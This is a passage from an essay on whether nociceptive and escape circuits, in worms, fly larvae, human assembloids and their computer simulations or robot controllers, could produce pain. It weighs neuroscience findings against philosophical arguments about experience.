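Goldman quotes Pașca as saying, "The assembloids themselves don't 'feel' any pain." Pașca explains that they transmit signals, which other centres in the brain would have to process before anyone had an unpleasant experience. Kirsty Bannister, a pain researcher who comments on the work in The Scientist's *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish*, agrees that assembloids can't model the experience of pain. She points out that they lack the pathway that runs from the brain back down to the spinal cord and adjusts the incoming signals.

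These are judgements about anatomy, since no test could have detected pain in the dish. They are reasonable but a little less secure than they sound, because Roger's case shows how unsure researchers still are about which centres produce the unpleasantness. Pașca also says the assembloids resemble an early stage of fetal development, which is another reason to doubt that they feel anything.

Few of the views above conflict with his. For a functionalist, the assembloid performs almost none of pain's functions, since it can't withdraw, learn to avoid anything or want the capsaicin to stop. For Seth, the cells are alive but don't make up an organism that maintains itself. Integrated information theory is harder to apply because the answer would depend on how strongly the tissue feeds back on itself, though the capsaicin would have no special importance either way.

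The assembloid has more than 250 times as many cells as a fly larva has neurons, and they are living human cells connected in roughly the right order. If the assembloid feels nothing because it lacks a body and the rest of the brain, then a simulated escape circuit on its own should feel nothing for the same reason, even if Searle and Seth are wrong about computers.

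## The worm's nociceptive avoidance circuit in simulation

Unlike the assembloid, which could not escape the capsaicin, the nematode *C. elegans* can move away from things that harm it, and biologists have traced much of the circuit it uses. When a crawling worm's nose meets something harmful, the worm stops and backs up, which biologists call a reversal. Often it then bends its head sharply towards its tail and crawls off in a new direction. Biologists call this bend an omega turn because the worm's body briefly looks like the Greek letter Ω.

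The worm also adjusts this escape to how hungry it is. Many researchers count that kind of adjustment as evidence of feeling in crabs or bees, so it matters how the worm does it and whether a program could do the same.

### From the nose to the reversal

The escape usually begins with ASH, a pair of sensory neurons with endings at the nose. Worm neurons have short code names, and most types come as a left and a right copy. Husson, Gottschalk and Leifer (2013) explain in *Optogenetic manipulation of neural activity in C. elegans* that ASH responds to nose touch, repellent chemicals and osmotic stress, which occurs when a very concentrated solution draws water out of the body.

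Researchers mainly test what a neuron does by ablating (killing) it and seeing what the worm no longer does, or by giving it a gene for a light-sensitive protein and switching the neuron on or off with light. Light is especially useful for studying ASH because natural stimuli rarely reach one neuron alone. *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* notes that about 32 of the worm's 302 neurons probably detect chemicals, and that other neurons in the head also sense nose touch. Activating ASH alone with light makes a worm reverse and turn, much as a real threat does, and brighter light makes both responses more likely.

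ASH connects directly to AVA, AVD and AVE, three types of interneuron that command backward movement. (Interneurons connect sensory neurons to motor neurons.) When researchers activated ASH with light, calcium rose in AVA and AVD, a sign that both had become more active. Electrodes also recorded a current in AVA after a touch on the nose or a flash of light on ASH. In another experiment, researchers kept ASH active and used a second light-sensitive protein to silence the command neurons temporarily. The worm stopped backing up, then started again when the silencing light went off. ASH had evidently kept signalling throughout, as one would expect of a nociceptor while a threat lasts.

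A less direct route runs through AIB and RIM. In *Decoding the intensity of sensory input by two glutamate receptors*, killing AIB stopped worms from reversing in response to weak quinine, a bitter chemical, but only partly stopped them when the quinine was strong. A strong threat can apparently trigger reversals by some other path. According to *Flexible motor sequence generation during stereotyped escape responses*, activating AIB alone produces reversals followed by omega turns, and silencing it while a worm escapes from a touch almost abolishes the turns.

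RIM's role is harder to determine. Activating it makes worms reverse, and it connects to AVA through gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly between cells. But Husson and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which silencing RIM also made worms reverse, even after the researchers killed AVA, AVD and AVE. Those researchers proposed that AIB can start a reversal by inhibiting RIM, through a pathway that either bypasses the command neurons or works alongside them. *A C. elegans neuron both promotes and suppresses motor behavior* likewise found that RIM can both promote and suppress reversals.

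AVA's part in reversals is clearer. The same study found that light on AVA makes a worm reverse at once, and that killing AVA and AVE together makes spontaneous reversals much rarer. *Inhibitory feedback from the motor circuit gates mechanosensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports experiments that activated five types of interneuron, including AIB, RIM and AVA, either while worms crawled forwards or just as they began to turn. Turning made a reversal less likely for every type except AVA, so AVA probably acts after the point where a turn blocks the signal. One class of motor neurons then drives the body backwards, and the SMD and RIV neurons produce most of the omega turn.

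The chain ASH → AIB → RIM → AVA is only one path through a small network. *NPR-9, a Galanin-Like G-Protein Coupled Receptor, and GLR-1 Regulate Interneuronal Circuitry* reports that killing either AIB or AVA cuts a feeding worm's spontaneous reversals by about half, and killing both cuts them by about 80 percent. If AIB worked only through AVA, killing both would have had no more effect than killing AVA alone.

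### Hunger and octanol

Octanol is an alcohol whose smell repels worms. A worm that meets dilute octanol while feeding quickly backs off a short way, and soon moves forward again to keep eating. A hungry worm keeps going for longer before it stops, then makes a long reversal and heads somewhere else. Oressia Zalucki, Deborah Brown and Brian Key, who brought together the experiments on this behaviour in 2023, treat it as a motivational trade-off, in which an animal accepts something aversive in exchange for a benefit, and how much it accepts depends on its need.

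Worms without ASH ignore dilute octanol whether they are hungry or not. But when researchers activate ASH directly with light, fed and hungry worms respond alike, so something besides ASH must adjust the response to hunger. Much of the adjustment is chemical:

- **Serotonin** speeds up the response. Neurons in the worm's throat called NSM release it when the worm eats bacteria, and it acts on receptors on ASH. Hungry worms behave like fed ones if researchers add serotonin to the dish, and fed worms behave like hungry ones if their NSM neurons cannot make it.
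- **Dopamine** also speeds up the response by acting on ASH. It comes from touch-sensitive neurons that bacteria stimulate. Worms that lack it are slow to react to octanol.
- **Octopamine**, a relative of noradrenaline, comes from neurons called RIC when there is no food. It blocks serotonin's effect on ASH.
- **Tyramine**, from which the worm makes octopamine, comes from RIM and also blocks serotonin's effect.

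The smell-sensing neuron AWC also contributes. It is active when there is no food, and food odours suppress it. Its activity prolongs reversals and makes the worm less likely to move forward afterwards. AIB receives input from both AWC and ASH, so it can combine signals about the absence of food and the presence of a threat.

These four chemicals are the only biogenic amines (small signalling molecules) that biologists have identified in the worm. *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions through biogenic amine-mediated modulation* warns against giving each of them one fixed job. Serotonin and octopamine oppose each other when worms avoid copper, but work together in fat metabolism. A modeller therefore cannot expect a "serotonin" variable to have the same effect everywhere.

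Even so, the mechanism behind the octanol trade-off could be very simple. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that octanol builds up a signal at 4 units a second in a fed worm and 2 in a hungry one, and that a worm reverses when the signal reaches 12. The fed worm reverses after 3 seconds and the hungry one after 6. Halving the rate is enough to make the hungry worm look as if it has weighed the smell against the chance of a meal.

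### What the 2025 simulations reproduce

Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, simulated 15 neurons that help decide whether a worm crawls forwards or backwards. AIB, RIM, AVA and AVE make up the reversal group. Instead of using integrate-and-fire neurons, the model follows each neuron's activity x, which stands for the brightness of a calcium-sensitive protein in a real worm:

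τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ σ(xⱼ)

The first term, fᵢ, is how neuron i would behave without its connections to other neurons. The second is the effect of gap junctions, which pull connected neurons towards the same level of activity. The third is the effect of chemical synapses. Here σ(xⱼ) equals xⱼ when xⱼ is positive and zero otherwise, and Aᵢⱼ is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The constant τ sets the speed of the whole network, and β sets the strength of the gap junctions' effect.

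The term for a neuron on its own is

fᵢ(x) = −2(x + 0.8)(x − 0.1)(x − 1) + dᵢ

where dᵢ is a bias that differs from neuron to neuron. With no bias and no input, x settles either at −0.8, a low state, or at 1, a high one. A steady push of a little over 0.56 tips the neuron from low to high, and it then stays high after the push ends. This gives the network a tendency to stick in one state and then switch, as a crawling worm does.

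The shape of f comes from recordings of how worm neurons respond to current, and the strengths of the gap junctions and the locations of the synapses also come from biological data. Morrison and Young fitted the rest. They estimated the sign and strength of each synapse, and each neuron's bias, by linear regression on 22 recordings of activity across the worm's brain, rather than assuming that more synapses make a stronger connection. They chose β by trying many values and set τ so that the simulated neurons switched about as fast as real ones.

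ASH is one of 112 neurons, separate from the 15, whose activity the model replays from recordings of real worms. To test ASH, Morrison and Young replaced its recording with artificial pulses, and the simulated reversals became longer and more frequent.

The regression had already given ASH excitatory connections to the reversal neurons, so the pulses were almost bound to have this effect, and Morrison and Young call the result unsurprising. It is still a modest success, because the regression used only wiring and recorded activity, neither of which labels ASH as a detector of harm. Other results are less encouraging. OLQ neurons help real worms avoid nose touch, but pulsing them made the simulated worm crawl forwards for much longer. The regression also made the connection from RIM to AVA inhibitory, whereas gene-expression data predict an excitatory one.

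The simulated worm also doesn't escape from anything. The 15 neurons cannot influence the replayed ones, so the pulses in ASH continue no matter how far the worm would have backed away.

Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025) come closer to simulating a whole animal in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*. Their system, modWorm, connects 279 neurons to muscles and a flexible body that moves through fluid in two dimensions. Forces on the body feed back into the nervous system. In the basic version, the strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses and a single value for each type of connection. Neurons that release glutamate or acetylcholine excite their targets, and neurons that release GABA inhibit them. Kim and colleagues did not fit individual neurons or synapses to the worm's behaviour, but they did adjust the injected currents to maximise how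 far the simulated worm travelled.

Their avoidance test bypasses ASH. They started the worm crawling forwards and, after six seconds, injected current for two seconds into ALM and AVM, touch neurons that also take part in the worm's tap-withdrawal response. The worm stopped and backed away. In another test, injecting current into RIV turned the worm's course by about 90 degrees, but not when they had deleted SMDV, a type of SMD neuron. They also simulated published ablation experiments on touch, and the results broadly agreed with those from real worms in 19 of 20 cases.

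The model also predicted that worms without the neuron AVA would barely crawl forwards after a touch near the tail, although biologists had long classed AVA as a neuron for backward movement. Kim and colleagues then killed AVA in real worms, and they averaged 19 micrometres a second after the touch, compared with 13 in the simulation. With AVA intact, the simulated worm averaged 142, and real worms moved at a similar speed. This is good evidence that the simulation captures something about how the worm's wiring produces movement.

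The simulations capture much less of the worm's chemistry. One variant of modWorm adds a channel through which tyramine inhibits neurons, but this hardly changed how the simulated worm crawled. Serotonin, dopamine, octopamine and the neuropeptides, another large family of signalling molecules, are missing. The recordings replayed in Morrison and Young's model may reflect the effects of these chemicals in the recorded worms, but the model cannot vary them. Neither simulation can therefore reproduce hunger or the octanol trade-off.

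The missing chemicals can also act quickly. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and measured how others responded, covering 23,427 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of a simulation based on the connectome, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides outside their synapses. Some of these signals took effect within seconds or less, often between neurons with no direct connection.

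Further tuning would not necessarily make up for what is missing. When Kim and colleagues tuned the strengths of modWorm's connections to match forward crawling, the error in the worm's posture fell to about 2 percent. But the tuned worm then responded to a touch near the head by crawling forwards, when it should have crawled backwards.

### Does the trade-off show experience?

Zalucki, Brown and Key do not claim that worms feel anything. They assume it for the sake of argument and follow where the assumption leads:

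1. Suppose that an animal that makes a motivational trade-off must feel the things it is trading off.
2. In the worm, five types of neuron (ASH, AWC, AIB, RIM and AVA) are necessary and sufficient for the trade-off between food and octanol.
3. Those five types should therefore be enough to produce the worm's experience.
4. But similar circuits in mammals do not produce experience.
5. So the worm's circuit probably does not either, and trade-offs are not good evidence of experience.

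For the fourth step, Zalucki and colleagues compare the worm's circuit with three parts of the mammalian nervous system. In the spinal cord, muscle stretch sensors connect to one pool of interneurons and then another, and some connections skip the first pool, much as ASH has both direct and indirect routes to AVA. The retina also has sensors, a middle layer of interneurons and an output layer. People can have visual sensations without it if a surgeon stimulates the optic nerve. The primary visual cortex, where most visual signals first reach the cortex, is also layered. Even when this area is damaged, stimulating other parts of the cortex can make people see flashes of light. Zalucki and colleagues also cite monkeys that went blind after surgeons removed large parts of the cortex but left the visual areas in place.

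In *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, the philosopher Weir credits Zalucki and colleagues as the first to examine this question at the level of individual neurons, and concludes that trade-offs alone are weaker evidence of feeling than many researchers had thought. That conclusion seems right, but the argument about the worm itself is less secure.

One weakness is the claim that the five neuron types are sufficient. Zalucki and colleagues acknowledge that no study had selectively switched RIM or AVA on or off and then measured the response to octanol, so they infer the roles of both from other kinds of reversal. Their evidence about AIB is puzzling, because killing AIB made hungry worms react as quickly as fed ones, but reducing its activity made fed worms react as slowly as hungry ones. The serotonin and most of the other signals about food come from neurons outside the five types. Every experiment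 also used a whole worm, with about 290 other neurons in place. The five types may well be the main path for this behaviour, but nobody has shown that they could produce it alone.

The third step doesn't follow even if they could. Fluent speech is good evidence that someone is conscious, but it doesn't show that the nerves that move the tongue produce consciousness. Similarly, a trade-off could be evidence that a worm feels something even if the feeling isn't located in the neurons that carry out the trade-off. Zalucki and colleagues could answer that if the five types fully explain the behaviour, a feeling elsewhere in the worm would explain nothing more. But that answer depends on the sufficiency claim, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

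The comparison with mammals has a different problem. A retina is a small part of a large brain and relies on other parts to combine the senses, learn from experience and control the body. The worm's circuit belongs to a nervous system that does all of this for the worm, combining touch, smell, temperature and hunger. Every conscious brain consists of parts that would probably feel nothing on their own, so the resemblance between five types of worm neuron and a retina is weak evidence about whether the whole worm feels anything.

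Moreover, lesions in mammals show only which brain regions mammals depend on. A mammal needs lungs to take in oxygen, but a worm absorbs it through its skin. Similarly, a monkey's blindness after losing much of its cortex is evidence that monkeys need that cortex to see, but it doesn't show that an animal that never had a cortex cannot experience anything. Even in mammals, the importance of the cortex is controversial. Weir describes a rival theory that places basic experience in the midbrain, partly because children born with almost no cortex have some abilities that normally involve consciousness. Key is one of that theory's strongest opponents.

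None of this gives a positive reason to think that worms feel pain. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein think that insects have an integrated model of the space around them, but that worms lack one and therefore have no experiences. Zalucki and colleagues reply that worms can learn their way through a simple maze. Irvine goes further than Barron and Klein. She thinks that 302 neurons are too few for consciousness, so any test for sentience that a worm passes must be flawed.

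Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, would rather improve the trade-off test than abandon it. They think the test should focus on how an animal makes the trade-off. In one experiment they discuss, bumblebees chose between sweeter sugar water at an uncomfortably hot feeder and weaker sugar water at a cool one. The bees had to pick a feeder before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar, so they must have relied on memory, whereas a worm that backs away from octanol is reacting to something it can smell at that moment. The distinction is sensible, but Brown and Birch admit it is unclear whether anyone has tested if people can make trade-offs just as well unconsciously. Without such a test, it is hard to say how strongly even the bees' behaviour supports sentience.

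The neurogeneticist Brembs says that a single inhibitory synapse explains the worm's trade-off between hunger and drying out. He also points out a risk in dismissing a behaviour as evidence of feeling once its circuit is known. Neurobiologists will keep explaining more behaviours this way, and if each explanation counts against feeling, eventually no behaviour could count in favour of it. People feel pain when they touch a hot pan, even though the circuit behind their response can also be explained.

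### A simulation of the same neurons

The dispute matters less for a simulation of this circuit than for the worm. If Zalucki and colleagues are right, the five types of neuron produce no experience in a living animal, and there is no more reason to think a software copy of them would. Their critics can defend the worm only by saying that the circuit never had to produce experience alone. If they are right, the best candidate for having experiences is the worm's whole nervous system, most of which is missing from a program that contains only the five types. Much the same applies to Morrison and Young's simulation of 15 neurons, in which the rest of the nervous system is a recording.

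ModWorm is harder to dismiss in this way because it includes a body and nearly all the worm's neurons. A functionalist who thought that living worms could feel pain would have to take seriously the possibility that a complete version could too. The present version is far from complete. It has no hunger, and Kim and colleagues have not shown that it does anything like the persistent fleeing that *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* describes in real worms.

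A setting that scales the input from ASH would be a fairly easy way to add hunger to either model. The simulated worm would then tolerate octanol for longer when hungry, so octanol would have a functional valence that depended on the worm's needs. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* argues that researchers can study this kind of valuation without assuming that the animal feels anything, and the same is true of a program. Because changing one number would be enough to produce this trade-off, it would give almost no reason to think that the program found octanol unpleasant.

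## The worm's tap-withdrawal circuit as a robot controller

If someone taps the side of a dish in which *C. elegans* is crawling, the worm usually backs up a short way. This looks much like its retreat from a noxious chemical and uses some of the same neurons, including AVA and AVD. But the tap is harmless, and the neurons that detect it are gentle-touch receptors, which *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* (Bozorgmehr, Ardiel and colleagues, 2013) lists separately from the worm's nociceptors. Simulating this reflex therefore simulates touch avoidance, not nociception, let alone pain.

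Engineers have kept the wiring of the worm's tap-withdrawal circuit and used it to steer robots. Their work helps show how much we can learn from a wiring diagram about what a simulated neuron is doing.

### Two reflexes in competition

A tap shakes the whole dish, so it stimulates touch neurons at both ends of the worm. The ones towards the head (a pair called ALM and a single neuron called AVM) drive the worm backwards through AVD and AVA. The PLM pair in the tail drives it forwards through PVC and AVB. Wicks showed in *A circuit analysis of habituation in Caenorhabditis elegans* that the worm's response depends on which reflex the tap recruits more strongly. For example, young larvae have not yet developed AVM, so they have two touch neurons at each end, and they move forwards about as often as backwards. Once AVM joins the circuit, more than 85 percent of responses are reversals.

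Two other neurons, DVA and PVD, probably help to combine the signals from head and tail. The distinction between touch and harm is a little less clear for PVD. Sanders, Nagy and colleagues (2013) report in *The Caenorhabditis elegans interneuron ALA is (also) a high-threshold mechanosensor* that worms lay eggs more slowly in response to intense mechanical stimuli, a response that also depends on PVD.

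The reflex fades with repetition, a change biologists call habituation. In 1990 Catharine Rankin and two colleagues tapped dishes of worms 40 times, at intervals of 10 or 60 seconds, and the worms backed up less and less. An electric shock brought the response back, which rules out tiredness. Bozorgmehr and colleagues describe a later experiment in which worms habituated to taps still backed away from heat as far as before. The change therefore probably happens in the touch neurons or their synapses onto the interneurons, not in the command neurons that both escapes share.

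Habituation, a simple form of learning, is poor evidence of feeling. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) cites studies of it in single cells, slime moulds and circuits made of memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them.

### Inferring signs from behaviour

In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) traced the touch pathways in electron micrographs and killed particular cells with a laser to see what the worm could no longer do. Micrographs don't show whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. In *A dynamic network simulation of the nematode tap withdrawal circuit*, Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin (1996) therefore simulated the circuit and predicted this by comparing the simulation with how worms respond to taps.

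Islam, DeFrancisco and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans*, set out the equations. The model has nine neurons, most of which stand for a left and right pair, and the voltage of each one follows

C dVᵢ/dt = (V_rest − Vᵢ)/R + Σⱼ nᵢⱼ g_gap (Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ mᵢⱼ g(Vⱼ)(Eⱼ − Vᵢ) + I_stim

The first term on the right is the leak back towards rest. The second covers the gap junctions, where nᵢⱼ is the number between two neurons and g_gap is the conductance of each. The third covers the chemical synapses, where mᵢⱼ is the number from neuron j to neuron i and their conductance g(Vⱼ) rises smoothly with the voltage of the sending neuron. I_stim is the input from the tap. C is the neuron's capacitance, which determines how much current it takes to change the voltage.

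Eⱼ, the voltage towards which a synapse pulls its target neuron, determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits. Later versions of the model set it at 0 millivolts for excitation and −90 millivolts for inhibition. If a neuron is at −40 millivolts, an open excitatory synapse therefore raises its voltage and an open inhibitory synapse lowers it.

The model has no muscles, so it needs a rule for turning voltages into behaviour:

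tendency to reverse ∝ ∫ (V_AVA − V_AVB) dt

The simulated worm counts as reversing if AVA stays well above AVB after the tap, as speeding up forwards if AVB stays well above AVA, and as not responding if the two are nearly equal. Nothing in these equations changes from one tap to the next, so the model doesn't habituate.

To test how far the result depended on the chosen values, Islam and colleagues varied the gap-junction conductance of three sensory neurons and calculated which response must follow across whole ranges of values. With the wiring unchanged, some ranges gave a reversal, others an acceleration and others no response.

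Hasani, Beneder and colleagues (2017), in *SIM-CE*, rebuilt the circuit in Simulink, a program for assembling equations as block diagrams. Their neurons are more detailed, with separate calcium and potassium currents. When they stimulated AVM, AVA became active and AVB fell silent, as expected when a worm backs away from a touch on the front of its body. This success is limited because they took the signs of the synapses from earlier work by Wicks and Rankin, which derived them from the worm's behaviour, so the model would be expected to reproduce that behaviour.

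### A pendulum and a rover

An inverted pendulum is a pole hinged to a cart, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lechner, Grosu and Hasani, 2017) likens this to the worm's choice between moving forwards and backwards, and uses the tap-withdrawal circuit as the controller. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, Hasani and Grosu, 2018) and *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) extend the idea to other tasks and a real robot.

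The circuit has 11 neurons and 28 synapses. Nine of the neurons come from the 1996 model, and the other two represent all the motor neurons that move the worm forwards and backwards. PLM, which senses touch in the worm's tail, is used here to signal that the pole is leaning one way, and AVM signals that it is leaning the other way. ALM and PVD receive the position of the cart. The forward motor neuron pushes the cart to the right, and the backward one pushes it to the left.

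The researchers kept the wiring and the sign of every synapse but let training change most of the rest, including how quickly each neuron responds, where its voltage settles and how strong each connection is. Training could reduce a connection's strength to zero, which in effect removes the connection.

The training method is adaptive random search, a form of trial and error. The program makes a small random change to all the adjustable values at once and runs the task several times. If the score improves, the program keeps the new values and makes the next change larger. Otherwise it goes back to the old values and tries a smaller change. The program compares scores outside the circuit, and the 11 neurons receive only the readings from the task, so a poor score does not act as a punishment for them.

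On the pendulum, the worm's wiring averaged 1,168.5 points in successful runs, and an ordinary fully connected network with the same number of neurons scored 1,177.5. Hasani and colleagues also trained ten circuits with the same numbers of neurons and synapses but random connections. Counting failed runs, these averaged 138 and the worm's wiring averaged 866. On a second task, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the worm's wiring scored 91.5 and the random circuits 54.

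The worm's wiring does make these tasks easier to learn, perhaps because it already contains two opposed routes from sensors to motors, which balancing a pole requires. A random circuit may have no useful route at all. Lechner and colleagues were surprised to find the two routes competing in the trained pendulum circuit as they do in the worm. AVM, AVD and AVA stopped the pole from falling to one side, and PLM, PVC and AVB stopped it from falling to the other.

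For the parking task, the circuit received the rover's position and orientation and a signal to start. AVA now controlled right turns and AVB left turns, and both could move the rover forwards. The researchers trained the circuit in a simulated car park, scoring it by the rover's distance from each of a series of checkpoints at a set time. After fewer than 5,000 rounds of training, they loaded the trained circuit onto a real Pioneer AT-3 wheeled robot. It drove forwards, turned left, turned right and parked reasonably well.

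### What AVA's activity is about

Strong activity in AVA accompanies backing away in the worm and a right turn in the rover. Someone who had only the wiring diagram could not tell whether AVA was responding to a touch, a falling pole or a parking space, so wiring alone does not settle what a neuron's state represents. This matters for any simulation of nociception, because the same diagram might work just as well if the input labelled "burn" were relabelled "y-coordinate".

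In living worms, the AVA interneurons take part in reversals after a harmless tap, after a repellent chemical reaches the ASH sensory neurons, and when there is no obvious stimulus. So even in the animal, AVA activity can't indicate harm by itself.

A functionalist can reasonably reply that nobody should have expected wiring alone to be enough, because a state's causal role also depends on how strongly and how quickly the parts affect one another. Training changed both, so the rover's circuit and the worm's are different causal systems even if they share a wiring diagram. If training reduced some connection strengths to zero, even the diagrams differ. The retrained neurons don't come close to the exact match that Chalmers's argument requires.

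The reply seems right, and the findings of Islam and colleagues support it, since changing the connection strengths while keeping the same wiring was enough to turn a reversal into an acceleration. But it is also a problem for anyone who hopes to find pain in a simulated connectome, because if the strengths matter this much, a modeller who guesses them from synapse counts hasn't yet copied the animal's causal organization either.

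The reply also doesn't cover the case where an engineer connects the simulated circuit to different sensors and motors but leaves all its strengths and time constants unchanged. The circuit's internal organization is then the same as before, but its activity no longer has anything to do with taps or crawling.

### A worm's network in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues did something close to this in *The digital sphinx*, a preprint from March 2026. They connected a network based on the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated body of an adult fruit fly. They set the connection strengths from synapse counts, a common shortcut, and did not adjust them afterwards. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the preprint appeared shortly after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and was partly a response to that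 announcement.

The fly's body has 148 sensors that report the angles of its legs and body and how these are changing. Brunton and colleagues fed these readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random mixtures, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, smell or something else. They trained a separate artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The training rewarded the model for matching the joint movements of real walking flies.

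The chimera walks much like a fly, although worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call the model "biologically meaningless". They think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, because all the learning took place in the translator.

*The digital sphinx* lacks controls that would help show how much the worm's wiring contributed to the walking, which is the main weakness of the work. In the public reviews, reviewers ask for the obvious ones, such as shuffling the worm's connections or replacing them with random ones. One reviewer points out that worms crawl rhythmically and flies walk rhythmically, so the worm's network might be contributing a real rhythm. The simulated neurons did rise and fall in a regular cycle, but Brunton and colleagues attribute this to the stepping legs, whose sensors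 kept driving the network in time with each step.

Even without those controls, the sphinx shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence about what is producing it. Its walking looks right, although nobody thinks that a worm's crawling circuit is at work in a walking fly. If a simulated larva rolled convincingly after similar training, there would be equally little reason to think that the larva's own escape circuit was responsible, and even less to think that the simulation felt pain.

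It also bears on the functionalist's reply, because this time training didn't change the connection strengths inside the worm's network. A functionalist can still say that a state's role includes its normal causes and its effects, and that both are different in the sphinx, where a neuron that once responded to touch now responds to a mixture of joint angles. That is reasonable as a claim about what the neuron's activity represents, but less clearly right about how a state feels. People who have lost a leg sometimes feel pain in the missing foot, so a pain can persist when the body part it seems to be about no longer exists. The robots and the sphinx show that wiring doesn't determine what a state is about, but they leave open whether a system that did feel pain would stop hurting if someone merely rewired its inputs.

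The reviews also raise the harder question of how the researchers could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start. They could not have learned this by watching it walk. A better test is to check a model's predictions in living animals, as Kim and colleagues did with AVA, but this is impossible for the sphinx because there is no such animal.

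## The fly larva's rolling escape circuit

Researchers can test their ideas about a fruit fly larva's neurons by switching the neurons on and off, and they have done this for its rolling escape. When a parasitic wasp stings a larva, or a hot probe touches it, the larva bends into a C shape, rolls sideways and then crawls away fast. Boivin and colleagues estimate that wasps parasitize over 60 percent of larvae in the wild.

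A larva is more likely to roll if it also senses vibration, such as the beat of a wasp's wings. Combining senses is important in some theories of consciousness. Feinberg and Mallatt, whose view Key and colleagues discuss, think an animal has experiences if its nervous system merges maps from different senses into one image of its surroundings and it can learn in complex ways to avoid harm and seek benefits. The rolling circuit can help show how much a nervous system needs to combine two senses.

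### When a larva rolls

Rolling is the larva's fastest way of moving and presumably its most tiring. It is one of several escapes. A poke in the middle of the body tends to cause rolling, but a poke on the head makes the larva freeze and back away, and one on the tail makes it crawl forwards. Researchers test this with fine filaments that bend at a known force, usually between 30 millinewtons, about the weight of three grams, and 120 millinewtons. A larva is more likely to roll if the same force is concentrated on a smaller spot.

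Larvae touched with a hot probe start rolling at about 38°C. Between 38 and 42°C they take a while to respond, and between 42 and 52°C they roll at once and keep rolling. Boivin and colleagues report that above 54°C, larvae rarely withdraw from the probe. There is no reason to think that 56°C harms a larva less than 50°C. As with the patients who lay still under curare, we can infer little about what is happening to the animal from its lack of response.

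### From the skin to the Goro neurons

The class IV neurons, the larva's main nociceptors, have branches that cover the whole body wall. They fire strongly above 38°C and also respond to hard pokes, acid and intense short-wavelength light. Their axons run into the ventral nerve cord, which biologists often compare to the spinal cord.

Ohyama, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2015), in *A multilevel multimodal circuit enhances action selection in Drosophila*, looked for the neurons that turn these signals into rolling. They took 586 genetic strains, each of which allowed them to put a heat-sensitive channel into a few types of neuron, and warmed the larvae to switch those neurons on. In 32 strains, a significant fraction of the larvae rolled. Two of these strains led the researchers to the Basin neurons, near the start of the circuit, and the Goro neurons, near its end. ("Goro" comes from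 the Japanese for rolling.)

All four types of Basin neuron receive many synapses from the chordotonal neurons, which detect vibration, but only Basin-2 and Basin-4 also receive many from the nociceptors. Ohyama and colleagues traced 301 neurons that receive input from either kind of sensor in one body segment. Only Basin-2 and Basin-4 consistently had more than five synapses from both.

The Goro neurons are a single pair in the thorax. Activating them made 76 percent of larvae roll, but the larvae didn't crawl away quickly afterwards. Activating Basin-4 produced both parts of the escape. The signal from the Basins can reach Goro in two ways:

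- **Through the nerve cord:** Basins excite neurons called A05q, which excite Goro. This route carries information from a few neighbouring segments.
- **Through the brain:** Basins excite A00c neurons, which run up to the brain. Other neurons there pass the signal to cells whose axons descend to Goro. This route collects information from the whole body.

Stimulating the Basins still excited Goro after the researchers had removed the brain. The escape circuit therefore seems to work without the brain, as in Pflüger's headless frogs. In an intact larva, though, the brain contributes, since silencing the A00c neurons made larvae less likely to roll.

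Other interneurons carry the nociceptors' signals alongside the Basins. *Nociceptive interneurons control modular motor pathways to promote escape behavior in Drosophila* (Burgos, Honjo and colleagues, 2018) describes a type called DnB, short for "Down-and-Back". DnB neurons became more active once a probe on the body wall reached 39°C, and silencing the class IV neurons cut this response by 68 percent. Weakly activating the neurons targeted in the DnB strain made larvae bend, while stronger activation made them bend and then roll. When the researchers also inactivated Goro, the larvae still bent but no longer rolled. Different downstream neurons therefore control bending and rolling, although the escape looks like one continuous action.

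A08n neurons also trigger rolling. Larvae need them to respond normally to harmful pokes and chemicals, but not to heat. Wave neurons in the front of the abdomen make the larva crawl backwards, and those further back make it crawl forwards, in both cases away from the threat. Basins matter for the response to harmful chemicals as well as to heat and stings. *An assay for chemical nociception in Drosophila larvae* reports that silencing all four types of Basin drastically reduced the response to a drop of 9 percent hydrochloric acid.

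Biologists know less about what suppresses rolling. Boivin and colleagues describe a feedback pathway that uses serotonin to weaken the signal from class IV neurons to the Basins and A08n. This pathway makes larvae raised on food containing a noxious chemical roll less when researchers activate their nociceptors. Neurons that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA also help set a clear threshold for rolling. Ohyama and colleagues found another feedback neuron in the subesophageal zone, a region between the brain and the nerve cord. It receives signals from the whole body and connects back to the Basins and to both routes to Goro.

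### Vibration and a simulated sting

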